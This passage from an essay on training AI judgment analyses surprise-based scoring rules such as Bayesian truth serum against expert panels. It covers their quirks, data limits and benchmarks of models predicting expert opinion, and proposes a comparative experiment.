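This works neatly only because the experts started from even odds. In general, the two forecasts are equal when the AI's probability matches the experts' prior. If the experts had started 80% sure that Philadelphia was the capital, an AI that was 70% sure would forecast an 81% "yes" share and an average forecast of 83.7%. The developer would conclude "no", although the AI thinks "yes" is more likely. It would be safer to ask the AI for the probability that "yes" will be the surprisingly popular answer, and score its answer with a proper scoring rule.

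The truth serum task has a similar quirk. If p is the AI's probability that Philadelphia is the capital, then:

- Expected score for "yes" = 0.160 × p − 0.196 × (1 − p)
- Expected score for "no" = −0.832 × p + 0.424 × (1 − p)

The two expected scores are equal when p is about 0.384, so the AI answers "no" only if its probability of "yes" is below that. At 45%, it rates "no" as more likely, but its expected loss is 0.04 points for answering "yes" and 0.14 for answering "no".

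Prelec's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only members of the panel, whose probabilities are 60% or 20%. The score in effect rewards the AI for answering like the kind of expert it most resembles, and under a logarithmic rule 45% is nearer to 60% than to 20%. The developer could instead give a fixed reward for naming the surprisingly popular answer, which moves the switching point to 50% whatever the experts' prior. But the AI would then get the same reward for a gap of half a point, which is probably noise, as for a gap of 20 points.

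### When opinion follows fashion

All of this assumed that the experts' answers depend on which city is the capital. Suppose "yes" is fashionable, and 70% of experts give that answer whichever city is the capital. They may all forecast 60% because they remember when "yes" was less fashionable, or all forecast 80% because they overestimate how fashionable it is now.

| What the experts forecast | Information score for "yes" | Information score for "no" |
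|---|---|---|
| 60% "yes" | +0.15 | −0.29 |
| 80% "yes" | −0.13 | +0.41 |

In the majority task the AI says "yes", and in the share task it says 70%. Learning anything more would not raise its reward in either task. In the truth serum task, it scores higher if it knows which mistake the experts make about one another. An AI that thinks both mistakes are equally likely does best by saying "no", with an expected score of 0.06 points, and knowing which mistake the experts make raises that to 0.28. Knowing that the capital is Harrisburg does not raise its score.

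In the original example, the same kind of calculation shows that knowing the capital raises the expected score from −0.02 to 0.29. The scoring formula is the same in both cases, so the AI will learn about whatever makes answers surprising, whether that is Pennsylvania or academic gossip. Surprise-based scoring also lets the AI exploit a sociological fact that consensus forecasting does not, namely what experts think their colleagues believe.

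### The case for surprise-based scoring

Someone who hopes to improve an AI's philosophical judgment this way needs something like the following argument:

1. The surprisingly popular answer among experts is right more often than the majority answer.
2. Rewarding surprisingly popular answers gives the AI noticeably different training from rewarding majority answers.
3. The AI gets better at predicting surprisingly popular answers mainly by getting better at working out what is true.
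4. This skill carries over to philosophical questions that no panel has answered.
5. So the AI will show better philosophical judgment than one trained to predict the consensus.

The first premise has decent support on questions like state capitals, where a few people know something that most don't. For philosophy, the comparison between the 2009 PhilPapers verdicts and specialists' opinions was inconclusive.

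The 2009 data are awkward for the second premise. The rule disagreed with the vote on only two of the 25 questions where it gave a clear answer, so an AI that always named the majority view would have picked the surprisingly popular answer 92% of the time. On moral realism, for instance, both methods reward the AI for saying that it is true. They part ways over whether reason or experience is the main source of knowledge. Consensus forecasting rewards "experience", while the truth serum gives about +0.28 for "reason" and −0.18 for "experience". (These scores and the ones below use the published ordinary averages in place of geometric means.)

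The truth serum score also differs from a vote because it depends on the size of the surprise. The gap in reward between the two answers is about 0.91 on whether aesthetic value is objective and 0.45 on whether God exists, so the AI gains about twice as much from choosing the higher-scoring answer on aesthetics. Training would concentrate on the questions where philosophers most misjudged their colleagues' views, which is an advantage only if the philosophers misjudged those views because they had missed good arguments.

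I find the third premise the hardest to believe. An AI learns to use whatever predicts the reward, and some predictors are easier to learn than the truth. In 2009, philosophers overestimated how science-minded their colleagues were, so an AI could have done well by picking the less science-minded answer whenever the vote was close, without evaluating any arguments.

Training the AI on many fields at once would deal with fashions within a single field, but not with habits that all forecasters share. A shortcut that works in metaphysics should fail in dermatology, and truth might be the only thing that makes answers surprisingly popular in every field. But if experts everywhere forecast too close to 50%, the majority answer will tend to be surprisingly popular everywhere, and the AI will learn to give it.

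As for the fourth premise, nobody knows how far such training carries over. A co-creator of *TASTE*, a test of research judgment described below, said in an online discussion that models would probably be a lot stronger already if improving them on one hard-to-check task made them much better at others.

### An outsider scored against the panel

If the AI knows more than the experts, none of the four tasks rewards it for an insight that hasn't affected the panel's answers or forecasts, and the truth serum task can penalize it for using that insight. In the earlier example of a misleading film that raised the "yes" vote to 90%, an AI that knew the whole story would score +0.16 for saying "yes" and −0.83 for telling the truth. The share task would reward it for forecasting 90%.

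This might not matter for years in a field where the experts are still better than the AI. But some of the best reasons to want an AI with philosophical judgment involve questions on which the experts may all be wrong.

Keeping the AI outside the group of experts also prevents the spiral towards a single answer that Mytsyk and colleagues saw when they rewarded only the information score, because nothing the AI says changes the experts' shares or forecasts. The developer also doesn't need the prediction score to reward the AI for accurate forecasts, since the experts supply the forecasts.

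The experts still need a reason to answer honestly. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a warning in Prelec's 2004 paper that honest answers stop earning much more than dishonest ones when people give the same answer for different reasons. This is normal in philosophy. One person accepts moral realism because they believe in God, and another because the arguments against it seem weak. These two may predict quite different answers from their colleagues, so "moral realism" doesn't correspond to the single impression that the theorem requires.

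### Small panels, scarce data and published results

Few fields could supply the large panel that the theory assumes. If ten experts are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, "yes" is surprisingly popular when at least eight of them say it. The rule therefore wrongly picks "yes" 17% of the time when Philadelphia isn't the capital, and wrongly picks "no" 7% of the time when it is. If the correct answer is "yes" for half of such questions and "no" for the rest, about 12% of the training labels are wrong.

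Random errors mostly just weaken the training, as in Wilson and colleagues' maths experiments, and an error rate of 12% would leave about three quarters of the signal. But these errors aren't entirely random, because they favour "yes", the popular answer, more often than "no". A panel of 40 experts wrongly picks "yes" less than 2% of the time, so a developer who can afford 400 expert opinions on a topic might do better asking 40 experts ten questions than asking ten experts 40 questions.

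The shortage of data is harder to get around. Training needs hundreds or thousands of questions for which experts gave both their own answers and forecasts of other experts' answers. The 2009 PhilPapers surveys covered 30. They inspired a similar survey in natural-language processing. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) collected researchers' views and their predictions of one another's views, focusing on controversies where the field might be wrong about its own opinions. Surprise-based scoring needs this kind of data, but these surveys provide far too little of it for training.

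The gap task partly removes the need for an expert panel. Once an AI can predict both experts' answers and their forecasts of each other's answers, it can supply a surprisingly popular answer to a question that no panel has seen. But the AI must first learn from paired answers and forecasts given by real experts, so panels are still needed to produce the training data.

Publishing the results also spoils the method for later surveys, which is roughly why PhilPapers dropped the metasurvey in 2020. Publishing an AI's accurate forecasts of expert opinion would have the same effect on those experts. Current models were probably trained on the 2009 results, so testing them on those questions would partly test their memory. A developer could avoid both problems by asking new questions and keeping the results private until training and testing are over.

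### Predicting what groups of experts think

These tasks are only useful if models can learn to predict experts. Even an old model, GPT-3.5, predicted average opinions fairly well. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated their agreement with 30 statements from 0 to 100. The statements concerned scientific realism, such as whether electrons exist independently of our theories. They told GPT-3.5 to impersonate each participant in turn and answer the same questions. The survey results came out after the model did, so it couldn't have memorised them.

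The average rating by the imitation philosophers differed from the real philosophers' average by 8.9 points per statement, and for physicists the difference was 8.4. The result for philosophers is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt included each person's stated position in the debate. For physicists it included only details such as their field and years of experience.

The model did worse on the spread of opinion. Real people's ratings were often spread across the whole scale or piled up at one end, while the imitations clustered around the middle of their range. For philosophers, the imitations' standard deviation was 12 points too small on average. A model with too small a spread could overestimate the size of a majority even if it got the average exactly right. Suppose the average rating is 60 and ratings follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 25, about 66% of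 people rate the statement above 50, but if it is 10, about 84% do.

Even with the right average, an error of nine points would be too big for some purposes. Six of the 16 clear two-answer verdicts from 2009 depended on smaller gaps, although the scales differ, since one measures agreement and the other votes. But the gap task needs only the difference between two forecasts to be right, so an AI that overestimated both by nine points would still get the gap right.

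A model can also simulate a whole panel of experts at once instead of impersonating them one at a time. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes a test that has each model do this ten times for a panel of security practitioners and compares the results with the published answers of 20 real practitioners. With only 20 people, a share near 50% has a sampling error of about 11 percentage points, so even a model that predicted the whole profession's answers perfectly would often appear to be wrong.

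Researchers can also ask a model what percentage of people hold each view. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares these stated percentages with the probabilities the model assigns to each answer when it responds to the question itself. The stated percentages matched the distribution of human opinion, while the probabilities reflected what the model would answer. A forecast can get the distribution nearly right and still rank the wrong answer first. If 51% of experts favour a view and the model forecasts 49%, it does very well at the share task but fails the majority task.

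*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that training models on a large collection of opinion polls markedly improved their forecasts of how groups within the general public would answer, even for groups, topics and surveys that weren't in the training data. So models can, in principle, learn the share task. None of these studies tested the other half of the gap task, which is to predict what people think their peers will say.

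### Predicting which research experts prefer

Models have been much worse at predicting individual experts' judgments about specific cases. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals, each in response to one of 45 motivating questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart, after discussion and with strong confidence. The AI has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

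By Baig and colleagues' estimate, other researchers would be right 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and none of the others did significantly better than a coin flip. Scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, and even GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models on general agent tasks, was near chance. (With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between models mean little.)

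The models failed partly because they often judged a proposal by how well it answered its motivating question. The researchers had been instructed not to focus on this, and the models saw the same instructions. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setting, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed models' probabilities by up to 25 points.

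The human figure also needs some caution. When two proposals answered the same question, researchers who hadn't yet discussed them agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, but only for judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about. In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss anything. One of *TASTE*'s creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

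Surprise-based scoring would be hard to add to the benchmark. Discussion made the labels more reliable, but the theory requires independent answers, and two researchers who have just persuaded each other aren't independent. Collecting answers and forecasts before the discussion would keep them independent, but at that stage the answers barely agreed more often than chance, so the scores would mostly reflect noise.

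*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals, over 90,000 in all, with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This fits the other evidence that models predict a field's general views reasonably well but are poor at predicting how its members will judge a particular proposal.

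A model that predicts experts poorly may still have good judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments when the results can be checked. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model decided what to try, and a separate coding agent carried it out. Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt by a human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computation (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An earlier model in the same series, Opus 5, scored near chance on TASTE.

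This shows why a developer should hesitate to train judgment by rewarding agreement with experts. Where a model is the better judge, consensus forecasting doesn't reward it for that and may teach it to give a worse answer. The two benchmarks cover different work, so they don't show that models have good taste in safety research and the experts are wrong.

### An experiment to compare the tasks

There seems to be no published test of surprise-based training against a panel of human experts. The closest is the work by Mytsyk and colleagues, in which the panel was the model itself. The idea is simple enough that somebody may well have proposed it informally, but the interesting question is whether it works, and a direct comparison could find out:

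1. Researchers ask experts in several fields yes-or-no questions about experiments that other people have finished but not published. Each expert gives an answer and forecasts how the others will answer. The experts haven't seen the results, and neither has the AI.
2. They train identical copies of one model on these questions, with a different task for each copy. Another copy gets the real results as its reward, to show how much improvement is possible.
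3. They ask every copy for the probability that each statement is true, using questions from fields that weren't in the training data, and apply a proper scoring rule to the answers.
4. They give every copy a set of philosophical arguments, in some of which they have planted a mistake, and count how many of the mistakes it finds.

The choice of questions matters because the surprisingly popular rule gained almost nothing on football games, whose results nobody could know in advance, but an expert with the right background might be able to work out the results of a finished experiment. Testing on new fields guards against shortcuts such as learning one profession's fashions. The planted mistakes give the philosophical part an answer key, although spotting a bad argument is only one part of philosophical judgment.

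Another copy of the AI would be worth training on truth serum scores calculated with the experts' forecasts shuffled among the questions, so that each answer is scored against a forecast made for a different question. The shuffled forecasts would still reflect general habits, such as expecting too many people to say "yes", but would contain nothing specific to the question being scored. If this copy did as well as the one trained with the correct forecasts, the experts' forecasts would be contributing no more than a general adjustment to the vote.

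The experiment would need many test questions. Suppose the copy trained on majority answers and the copy trained on truth serum scores disagree on 8% of the questions, which is how often the rule and the vote disagreed in 2009, and the truth serum copy is right in two thirds of these disagreements. The researchers would then need about 70 disagreements, and therefore about 850 questions, to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A test with 30 questions, like the PhilPapers Survey, would produce two or three disagreements.

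A pilot could be much cheaper if it used Wilkening and colleagues' 500 science statements, which already come with people's answers and forecasts, though from ordinary respondents instead of experts. Today's best models would judge most of these statements correctly, so the pilot would need a small model that gets many of them wrong.

I suspect the copy trained on the share task would be hard to beat. It needs no forecasts from the experts, and knowing the truth already helps it whenever the truth affects what experts say. If it found as many planted mistakes as the truth serum copy, there would be little reason to ask experts to forecast one another's answers. If the truth serum copy did better on the science questions but no better on the planted mistakes, it would have learned something about when scientists are wrong but would be no better at philosophy.
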